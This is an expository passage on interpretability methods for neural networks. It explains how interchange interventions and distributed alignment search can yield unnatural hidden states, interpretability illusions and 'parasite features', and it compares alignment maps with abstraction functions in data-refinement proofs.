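Researchers instead limit which interventions they test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* defines an *input-restricted* intervention as one whose replacement values come from a run on some input, or from a run that already contains such an intervention. An algorithm is an input-restricted abstraction of a network if the two agree under all such interventions. According to the paper, machine learning practitioners typically use this weaker notion.

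It rules out forcing y₁ to 1.5, which no input produces. It does not guarantee a natural hidden state, because it restricts only the replaced part, not how that part combines with the rest. For example, the failed swap of the toy network's first neuron produced the activations (0.60, 0.94), two values that each occur in natural states but never together. In rotated coordinates this state is (0.88, 0.68), which violates the invariant that each coordinate is 0 or 1.

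### When swaps stay among natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state if and only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take.

One direction is immediate, because a swap only makes such combinations. For the other, we assume that no swap leaves the set. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state with the right first coordinate, then copying in the second coordinate from a natural state that has the right value there, then the third, and so on. Every step is a swap, so the finished combination is also in the set. The same argument works for groups of rotated coordinates, which is the case that matters for DAS.

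The natural states of the toy network pass this test after the rotation, since all four combinations of 0 and 1 occur. They fail it before the rotation because each neuron takes four different values and only four of the 16 combinations are natural. Swapping the first neuron therefore produces a state that is not natural in 12 of the 16 pairs of base and source. The network still gives the algorithm's answer for 11 of those 12, so a researcher who happened to leave out the one pair where it doesn't would report an IIA of 100%.

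Representation invariants differ in the same way. If the fractions package requires only a nonzero denominator, outside code can copy a numerator from one fraction to another without breaking the invariant. If the package keeps fractions in lowest terms, copying the numerator of (2,3) into (1,2) breaks the invariant, because the result, (2,2), is not in lowest terms.

Few sets of natural states are likely to pass. Grant and colleagues give the example of states that fill a disc. A disc of radius 1 centred on the origin contains (1,0) and (0,1), but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1,1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes pass. Any correlation between a variable and the rest of the hidden state can make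 a set fail.

#### Measuring the divergence

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three intervention methods move hidden states in language models away from the natural ones. The first is Boundless DAS, which they tested in the experiment where Wu and colleagues asked a model about prices. The second adds the average difference between two groups of hidden states. The third uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned directions.

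They compared the resulting states with natural ones by the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of states into the other. It is calculated with optimal transport, the technique behind PLOT. As a baseline, they computed the same distance for the natural states that the interventions should have reproduced. For all three methods, the distance after the intervention was larger than the baseline.

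This result shows that different kinds of intervention diverge. It doesn't show what share of individual swaps diverge, because the measure compares whole collections. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence does not by itself make a method invalid.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports much less departure from natural states in Google's model Gemma 3. It compared the change in hidden states after an intervention with the natural variation over 3,000 trials. The length of the vector changed by a factor between 0.91 and 1.10, within the range for 90% of natural pairs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed above 0.99. However, the natural states were so nearly parallel that 95% of pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997. Cosine similarity therefore barely distinguishes one trial from another, and it could easily miss a forbidden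 combination in a few dimensions.

The same study has a better argument that divergence alone did not cause the effect. Interventions at the next token position diverged about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Outside code that writes into a stack's unused cells does no harm, because no later operation reveals the change. Grant and colleagues defend some interventions on similar grounds. Let ψ be the rest of the network's computation and X a set of hidden states. A change v is in the *behavioural null space* if

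$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

Some changes to a network's internal state don't affect the output, even though they may lead to a state that no input produces. In the simplest case, the next layer's weights multiply the change to zero. In another, later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, so its size can take an unusual value without changing the output.

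Whether unnatural states are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An unnatural state that gives the same answers as a natural one doesn't undermine the claim that a subspace controls the network's answer. It may undermine a claim about how later layers reach that answer, because a change can alter their activations and still cancel out before the output. Researchers sometimes need unnatural states, for instance to test that a direction has no effect.

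*Pernicious* divergence occurs when an unnatural state activates a part of the network that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit adds up these outputs and classifies the state as class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B state, which should turn it into class A.

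| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to class A in both cases, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the first case it changes only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. A researcher who looked only at answers would count the first case as a success, although it is no evidence of how the circuit normally recognises class A.

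The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes, which Grant and colleagues call a *dormant* behavioural change. They add a later layer with a third possible answer, class C, which depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. After the intervention on the first case, the network answers "class A" when that number is below 0.75 and "class C" when it is above. With natural states, class C wins only if the number exceeds 1.25. Tests that only use numbers below 0.75 would therefore find nothing wrong.

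Search trees with out-of-order keys have the same kind of fault, which lookup and deletion expose but insertion does not. A programmer can tell from the code which operations rely on the order, whereas Grant and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a network in every possible context.

#### Testing whether a divergence is harmless

The defence that leaving the natural states does no harm is therefore strongest when someone has tested it across contexts and the claim is only about the network's output. Grant and colleagues propose taking a state after an intervention, finding the nearest natural states of the intended class, and fitting a flat surface through them. The divergence is the part of the state that lies off this surface. The test is to add the divergence to many other natural states and check whether the network's output changes by more than a small tolerance.

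The procedure is approximate. It assumes that natural states look locally flat, and it can miss dormant changes in contexts that the test set leaves out. It also does not cover claims about the steps between the chosen layer and the output. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to classify a divergence as harmful for an arbitrary claim.

### Keeping interventions near natural states

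One can also try to avoid the divergence. After a successful swap, the algorithm's variables should have certain values, and other inputs may produce those same values without any intervention. Grant and colleagues average the hidden states of such inputs and train the alignment map to bring the swapped state closer to that average. With h* for the state after the swap and h_CL for the average, the *counterfactual latent loss* for one swap is

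$$\mathrm{Loss}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^{*} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^{*}, h_{CL})$$

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary DAS loss.

In the experiment about prices, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This required generating extra prompts because the original data rarely contained an input with exactly the right values.

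They got more detailed results with artificial hidden states. Two coordinates determined each state's class, out of ten. One was near -1 or 1, and the other was near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Sixteen further coordinates contained only noise. They trained a small network to recognise the classes, then learned one alignment map with the ordinary DAS loss and another with a version of the new loss that applies only to the coordinates aligned with variables. The table gives the results for classes left out of the maps' training.

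| Loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters, while the IIA had little room to improve. The benefit was clearer when Grant and colleagues trained a map on one cluster of classes and tested it on another with different spacing, where the new loss gave a higher IIA than the ordinary one. Over 30 training runs, larger divergence went with lower IIA on the unfamiliar cluster and accounted for 73% of the variation in it. So far this evidence comes only from artificial data with two relevant coordinates.

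A state can also be close to the average of natural states without being natural itself. In the three-unit circuit, the average of the two natural states for class A activates none of the units, so the circuit does not recognise it as class A. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden parts of the network.

An alternative is to follow the shape of the natural states. Weekdays lie roughly on a circle, so a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with a curve fitted to the activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving along the curve gave answers closer to the model's normal outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same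 for hidden states that track the mean of a distribution between 300 and 700. Both studies moved hidden states gradually and did not swap parts between inputs, but a fitted curve is one way to write down an approximate invariant.

### Sorting inputs by whether the map works

An alignment can also fail on natural inputs, as it did for the logical formula "(A and B) or C". To sort the inputs, Li and colleagues call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. They then search for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

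In one experiment, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model first finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then retrieves the name from there. Li and colleagues tested this by copying the whole hidden state at the question's last token, after layer 15. Only 24% of the pairs were consistent with the hypothesis, although the model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

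Success varied with the statement's position in the list. The bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the six in between fell outside it. A classifier given only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs among them were consistent. For a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features of the hidden state, the figures were 98% and 97%, so position alone does not fully describe where the hypothesis holds.

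This second classifier is the closest researchers have come to a written representation invariant, since it predicts from a hidden state whether the map applies. But high scores within a bucket can mislead. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the language spoken in a given city. Li and colleagues trained a version of DAS to change the language without changing other facts about the city, such as its country or time zone. The IIA on new pairs was 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%.

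Within the English bucket, however, nearly every swap replaces English with English, so a map that did nothing would also pass. Successful swaps between languages would show that the subspace controls the language, but most of those swaps failed. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. Before treating a bucket as the domain of a read-out, one has to check that the variable takes different values inside it.

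A bucket also excludes a different kind of state than a representation invariant does. The invariant for search trees excludes out-of-order trees, which correct operations never produce, so a client never encounters them. Li and colleagues kept only inputs that the model answers correctly before they sorted them into buckets. The questions about the middle of the list are therefore ordinary inputs that Gemma handles well, but the hypothesis doesn't describe how. The corresponding proof for a data structure would cover only some of the sets that clients actually store.

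## Whether the mapped part of the state is the part the system uses

A correctness proof can cover every legitimate state of a data structure without showing which part of the state produces the answers. Suppose a programmer gives the search tree an extra field that logs every insertion and deletion. Lookups still search the tree, and no operation reads the log. If a client inserts 1, 2 and 3 and then deletes 2, the tree holds 1 and 3, and the log has four entries.

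Anyone with the log can reconstruct the set by replaying the entries, starting from the empty set. This gives {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and finally {1, 3}. Write t for the tree, ℓ for the log and replay(ℓ) for the final set. Then

$$A(t,\ell) = \mathrm{replay}(\ell)$$

is an abstraction function that ignores the tree completely.

### A correct proof about an unread log

The proof needs an invariant with two conditions: the tree is in order, and it holds the same set as the log, so that set_tree(t) = replay(ℓ). An empty tree with an empty log satisfies both. Insertion adds an entry at the end of the log, and

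$$\mathrm{replay}(\ell \;@\; [\text{insert } x]) = \mathrm{replay}(\ell) \cup \{x\}$$

This is the commuting diagram for insertion, and it holds whatever the code does to the tree. Deletion works the same way. The tree matters only for the invariant, which requires each operation to keep the tree consistent with the log.

Lookup searches the tree, so it returns whether x is in set_tree(t). By the invariant, x is in set_tree(t) exactly when it is in replay(ℓ). All of Hoare's obligations therefore hold. The original function set_tree would work equally well, since it returns the same set as replay for every legitimate state.

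Yet removing the log from the program would not change any lookup. Data refinement shows that the answers are right, which is all programmers need from it. But a researcher who wanted to know where the program keeps the set it searches would get the wrong answer from this proof.

An interchange intervention gives the right one. Take a base state that holds {1, 3} and a source state that holds {1, 2, 3}, and look up 2 after copying one field from source to base:

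| Copied field | Prediction if lookups use that field | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| log | present | absent |
| tree | present | present |

Either swap breaks the invariant because the tree and the log now disagree. Lookup still works because it needs only an ordered tree. The test rejects the log, even though a classifier could perfectly predict the set from it.

### How a swap can exploit an unread signal

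In this experiment, the experimenter either copies a whole field or leaves it alone. With a learned rotation, the experimenter can also swap a combination of several coordinates, and that combination can pass the test even if the network uses none of those coordinates in the hypothesized way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

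$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Like the log, the unit h₁ tracks the input but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. The unit h₂ is *dormant* because it is 0 for every input, though a nonzero value would strongly affect the output. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output.

Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

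| Swapped direction | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its component along the mixture is (2, 2, 0). Adding 2 to h₁ doesn't change the output, but adding 2 to h₂ raises it by 4, as the hypothesis predicts. The output changes as predicted for every pair of inputs, so the mixture has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

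The signal comes from h₁ and reaches the output through h₂, but only the swap connects h₁ to h₂. A similar experiment could mislead someone about the search tree. Suppose lookup also checked a list of overrides that the program always leaves empty. An experimenter could control lookups by copying entries from the log into that list, although the program itself never moves anything from the log to the list.

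Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. Grant and colleagues point out that it always involves unnatural states, because the dormant direction takes a value that no input gives it.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, determine whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this position to copy the other name.

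The *MLP* of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. It is the half of the layer that processes each token separately, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in this task. The MLP expands a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons and then compresses them back to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, which leaves a lot of room for signals like h₁.

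Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find two directions for the name's position, one in the activations of the MLP's neurons and one in the hidden state after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect the next step of the computation, and swapped activations along what remained. For the hidden state, they defined this part as whatever has no effect on where the three main name-copying heads attend.

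The table gives two measures of success. The first is how much of the gap between the two names' scores the swap removed, where more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average. The second is the share of cases in which the model predicted the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap.

| Location | Swapped part | Gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | everything | -8% | 0.0% |
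| MLP neurons | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons | DAS direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| hidden state | everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| hidden state | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| hidden state | DAS direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the hidden state, all three swaps have a similar effect. In the MLP, swapping a single direction has an effect that replacing all 3,072 neurons does not. This fits the illusion, because swapping the mixture gives the dormant direction an unnatural value, while replacing every neuron leaves it at a natural one.

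In another test, Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, trained a new direction on its neurons, and added the resulting change to the output of the real MLP. The swap reduced the gap even more than the original direction had. The effect seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network rather than on anything it learned. In the Alpaca study, DAS failed to find a working variable in a network with entirely random weights, but in Makelov and colleagues' test the rest of the network was trained, and its hidden states already contained the name's position.

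### A disagreement about what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and make three main objections. Several of them had developed DAS.

Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The share of the gap removed can be large even if no answer changes. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. The two groups agree on the data, since Wu and colleagues got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state when they repeated the experiment.

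Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These swaps often succeeded, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this success shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

The second objection is that the test of removing the ignored part seems to reject a correct answer. Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃ in the toy network, the unit that everyone agrees is the right one. The output depends on the hidden state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shortened vector for the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

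This calculation depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as is normal for a swap along a direction. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does this, and they expect it to strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. With rescaling, the state after the swap is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because its remaining part points in the same direction, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and does better than h₃. Because the toy network has only one output, it cannot show whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are more informative because the remaining part can point in many directions there.

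The more general point behind the objection still holds. Inputs make hidden states vary in many directions, and the next layer may ignore some of those directions. Even when the network uses a variable, it can ignore part of that variable's representation.

Finally, Wu and colleagues offer a different reading of the toy network. If one measures the hidden state along the mixture of h₁ and h₂ and along their difference, the network computes

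$$y = x - x + x$$

In this description the mixture holds a real copy of the input, which the difference normally cancels. Swapping the mixture replaces only the first x with 5, which gives 5 - 1 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network allows this reading, but they doubt that it applies to GPT-2. Their theory predicts such a direction in every MLP between two components that communicate, even if the MLP has random weights, and they find it implausible that all of these MLPs contain strong signals that cancel out.

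The disagreement is partly about which claim a swap should support. If a direction controls the output, that is a fact about the network, but the network may not use that direction to solve the task. Here, the failure of the whole-MLP swap is evidence that it does not. But the GPT-2 example could not show that a spurious variable can reach a high IIA on new inputs, which is the result that would worry DAS users most.

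### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) supplied that evidence in *Parasite Features*. They start with a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and imagine adding a neuron that is -1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every input. But a map can combine the neuron with the direction that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combination then makes the subject's gender control the verb, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "are".

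The added neuron corresponds to the log. Real models have no such neuron, but they have many directions that separate inputs by some property. Sutter and colleagues call a direction *discriminative* if it separates hidden states into two classes, such as masculine and feminine subjects. A direction is a *steering direction* if pushing the hidden state far enough along it produces one output behaviour and pushing far enough the other way produces the opposite behaviour. A *parasite feature* is a supposed variable that an alignment map creates by connecting a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the network does not connect them.

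This problem is broader than the illusion in GPT-2. The network may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction need not be dormant. A swap can therefore produce a state close to states that other inputs produce naturally.

#### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three assumptions:

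- The hidden state has a steering direction for the output behaviour.
- It has a discriminative direction for the input property.
- The two classes are compact and far enough apart that one map can change the output whenever source and base differ in the property, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

Swapping one coordinate can take the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiply it by a factor k, and add the result along the steering direction. This factor must be large enough for differences between classes and small enough for differences within a class.

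Suppose masculine subjects lie between -1.1 and -0.9 on the discriminative direction and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. Two subjects of different gender then differ by at least 1.8, and two of the same gender by at most 0.2. Suppose also that natural states lie between -0.5 and 0.5 on the steering direction, and that the output is sure to change beyond 2 or -2. A swap between classes may have to move a state from -0.5 to beyond 2, so 1.8k must exceed 2.5. A swap within a class must not move a state from 0.5 to 2, so 0.2k must be below 1.5. Any k between about 1.4 and 7.5 satisfies both conditions. In general, a suitable factor exists if

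$$\frac{m + s}{2d} < \frac{g}{p}$$

where s is the steering threshold, m the largest distance of a natural state from zero along the steering direction, g the smallest distance of a natural state from a threshold, d the distance of each class from zero along the discriminative direction, and p the spread within a class. The two directions must not be parallel, but they may be at right angles, and they may have nothing to do with each other.

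The proof also relies on an unstated fourth assumption, that the network already agreed with the algorithm before the swap. It needs this because, for swaps within a class, it shows only that the network's answer stays the same.

Rotations are more limited because they must read the difference and write the change along the same direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions works best but transfers only half the difference, so k cannot exceed 0.5. Sutter and colleagues therefore need stricter conditions for rotations. In the gender example, d would have to exceed 2.5, so the two classes would have to lie more than 5 apart instead of 1.8. The classes must also vary little along both directions. A rotation can still succeed if the rest of the network responds strongly to the steering direction, as the toy network does with its weight of 2 on h₂.

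#### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They made up a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so a competent model would be unlikely to follow the rule.

Their maps were slightly richer than rotations. After rotating the whole hidden state, they applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, which can stretch and skew the plane they span, and then swapped one of the two. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. The swaps strongly affected the verb in many layers, especially layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

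They repeated the experiment with two other models. The table converts their logarithmic results into the average factor by which the best swap raised the odds of the verb form that the made-up rule predicts.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the ordinary rotation worked as well as the richer map. This suggests that rotations can find parasite features in practice, although Sutter and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

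A feature like this could mislead researchers if the hypothesis behind it sounded reasonable. This one would not, because no researcher would propose that English verbs agree with the subject's gender.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The benchmark MIB includes the carry in addition as a hypothesized variable in Llama-3.1-8B. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but the carry had not been found using rotations. A natural next step is to try a richer map than a rotation.

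Sutter and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama's addition with the map they had used for gender. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums that Llama solves correctly and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. In layer 20 the swaps gave the predicted answer with high accuracy, which by the usual standard meant that they had found the carry.

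#### Where the natural states lie

To see how the map achieved this, Sutter and colleagues picked many points in the plane formed by its two special coordinates, moved the hidden state of a randomly chosen sum to each point, and recorded how the answer changed.

Sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal of the plane. Both groups lay in a region where moving a hidden state did not change the answer. The regions where the answer rose or fell by ten lay on either side, along the other diagonal. Llama therefore does not use the difference between the two groups as a difference of ten. The map turns movement along one diagonal into movement along the other.

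The same procedure gave a different result for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia. States for singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and states for plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. Moving a state from one group's natural position to the other's was enough to change the verb.

Such a plot shows directly whether a variable's natural values produce the outputs they should. It is easy to inspect in two dimensions, but many aligned subspaces have more than two.

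#### Adding seven instead of ten

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether the number ten was special. For each number from 1 to 9, they trained a new map so that swapping the supposed carry would change the answer by that number. Each map succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases.

A carry never adds seven to a sum, so these maps cannot have found a variable that Llama uses for addition. The map for ten works about as well, so its success is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry. This control resembles the experiment in which Boundless DAS made a random network answer "dog" and "give". Researchers can run it for almost any variable. The control shows that a map can produce the result even when the hypothesis is false, but it does not rule the hypothesis out. Sutter and colleagues stress that Llama might still represent the carry non-linearly.

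The earlier finding that the results of small sums are available in Llama after layer 18 may explain why these maps work. If a hidden state in layer 20 already contains the answer, shifting that state in the right direction could raise or lower the answer by any amount.

#### Removing the subspace

If a network relies on a subspace, removing it, which is called *ablation*, should cause mistakes. Sutter and colleagues set both special coordinates to zero in layer 20, ran the rest of Llama's computation, and compared the result with that of removing two random dimensions.

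| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| intact model | 99.1% |
| without the subspace that the map found | 98.8% |
| without a random two-dimensional subspace (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so many sums should go wrong if Llama depends on this subspace for the carry. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small a drop for that kind of dependence. The subspace may still have some relevance, because the drop is a little larger than expected from the random trials, whose results varied by about 0.13 points.

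Ablation can also miss a variable that the network does use. Studies have found that later parts of a language model sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. A data structure could do the same if lookup normally searches the tree but rebuilds it from the log when the tree is missing. Deleting the tree would then change no answers, even though every ordinary lookup uses it. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat their result as strong evidence rather than proof.

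For the made-up gender rule, ablation cannot help, because the model never followed the rule and has no performance to lose.

### What other checks can establish

Testing a map on new inputs is essential, as Wu and colleagues argue, because DAS can overfit to a few examples. But it does not rule out parasite features, because a map can generalise well if the two directions it connects are general. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37.

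Requiring interventions to stay close to natural states would expose the toy network's mixture, which needs an unnatural value of h₂, but it could miss a parasite feature whose steering direction is active in ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching the hidden states between layers instead of the neurons inside an MLP, because everything a layer passes on at that token goes through the hidden state. But Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features in those hidden states.

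Knowledge of the task is sometimes enough to reject a map. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, so a map that links them must be spurious. But a carry does add ten to a sum, so the evidence against a map that links those two has to come from the geometry, the other numbers and the ablation. Sutter and colleagues do not define in general when two directions in a network are unrelated, and give only conditions that they believe are sufficient.

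A programmer can settle the question about the log by searching the code for operations that read it. The closest equivalent for a network is to find which components write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2. They calculated the hidden-state direction that most strongly affects which name the copying heads attend to. Its cosine similarity to the direction from DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the heads known to detect the repeated name write to the DAS direction. Together with the swaps, these results connect the variable to the inputs that set it and the components that use it.

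Tracing of this kind requires knowing which components to examine. Makelov and colleagues could rely on an analysis by Wang and colleagues. They found no part of the hidden state after layer 8 that all later components ignore. Looking at one component at a time can also miss a variable. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately for the name's position, the IIA was 0% for every head, although the hidden state after that layer gave about 70%. Heads 6 and 10, the most important for the position, together reached less than 20%, because the signal was spread over many heads.

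## How complicated the map is allowed to be

An alignment map only slightly more complex than a rotation found a carry in Llama that Llama probably does not use. Programmers don't have this problem with abstraction functions, which they can make as complicated as they like. If the program in the earlier example had to store the set in the log alone, without the search tree, recovering the set might take a complicated function, but the program would still rely on the log to store the set.

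### A set stored as nothing but a log

Suppose a programmer removes the tree. Inserting or deleting a number x now only appends "insert x" or "delete x" to the log. To look up x, the code reads the log backwards until it finds an entry about x. It reports "present" if it finds an insertion, and "absent" if it finds a deletion or no entry. After a client inserts 1, 2 and 3 and then deletes 2, a lookup for 2 reads only the last entry, while a lookup for 1 reads all four.

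The abstraction function replays the log from the beginning:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{replay}([\,]) &= \{\} \\ \mathrm{replay}(\ell \;@\; [\text{insert } x]) &= \mathrm{replay}(\ell) \cup \{x\} \\ \mathrm{replay}(\ell \;@\; [\text{delete } x]) &= \mathrm{replay}(\ell) \setminus \{x\}\end{aligned}$$

Every log is legitimate, and these equations already contain Hoare's obligations for the initial state and the two operations. Only the obligation for lookup remains:

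$$\mathrm{lookup}(\ell, x) = \big(x \in \mathrm{replay}(\ell)\big)$$

The proof is by induction on the length of the log. Both sides are false for the empty log. If the last entry is about x, it gives both sides the same value. If it is about another number, it changes neither side, so the equation holds because it holds for the shorter log.

With a million entries, replay would take a million steps and build a set that the program never builds. Replay appears only in the proof, so it doesn't slow the program down, but it also can't do any of the program's work. Suppose a faulty lookup returns "present" whenever the log contains an insertion of x. It will return "present" for 2 even after the client has deleted it, while replay gives {1, 3}. The obligation fails, and even a cleverer abstraction function can't fix it, because the left side of the equation contains only the code.

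### An alignment map runs during the test

Now let φ be any alignment map, f the layers after the chosen one, and D the matrix that keeps the aligned subspace. A successful interchange intervention satisfies

$$f\Big(\varphi^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\varphi(h_b) + D\,\varphi(h_s)\big)\Big) = a(b,s)$$

where a(b,s) is the algorithm's answer. Here the map and its inverse are on the left, together with the network. They run in the middle of every tested forward pass, and the remaining layers receive whatever vector the inverse returns. A powerful enough map can therefore carry out the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

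This contrast is an inference from the two definitions, not a result taken from either literature, and it is open to several objections.

An invertible map can affect the result of a swap, even though its inverse undoes it when nothing is swapped. After a swap, the inverse usually receives a combination of coordinates that no input produces, so its value there can be chosen freely.

Programs can run abstraction functions too. Lookup could replay the whole log and then check whether x is in the resulting set. Replay would then be part of the program, so users would get its answers and wait while it runs. An alignment map runs only during the experiment. Afterward, the network runs without the map or any computation it contributed.

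Probes are a more serious counterexample. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from hidden states. It never runs inside the network, yet a large probe can compute a variable that the network has not, as a read-out could have computed word entailment from the two words in BERT's hidden state. A complicated map that stays out of the computation is therefore harmless only if the claim is about the system's answers, as it is in data refinement. A claim that the network has already computed a variable also requires a limit on how complicated the read-out can be. The alignment map, too, could do some of the computation attributed to the network.

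Rotations run during the test too, so the argument does not determine how complicated the map may be. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps, and under stricter conditions even rotations, can create parasite features. Placing no limit on the map's complexity has much worse consequences.

### Any algorithm fits any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues allow the alignment map to be any invertible function. They prove that, under five assumptions, every network and every algorithm for the same task have an alignment map under which they agree on all input-restricted interventions. These include all interchange interventions.

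| Assumption | What it does in the proof | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One can list the possible inputs one by one | leaves hidden states that no input or swap has used up | yes for text and digital images |
| Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer | lets the map recover any variable from the hidden state | almost surely for transformers with random weights |
| At every layer, each possible answer has a hidden state that produces it without a tie | gives the map somewhere to send each swapped state | some language models cannot produce certain tokens, but this seems rare |
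| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | gives each variable its own coordinate and keeps the other information | likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | makes network and algorithm agree when there is no swap | only for networks that have learned the task |

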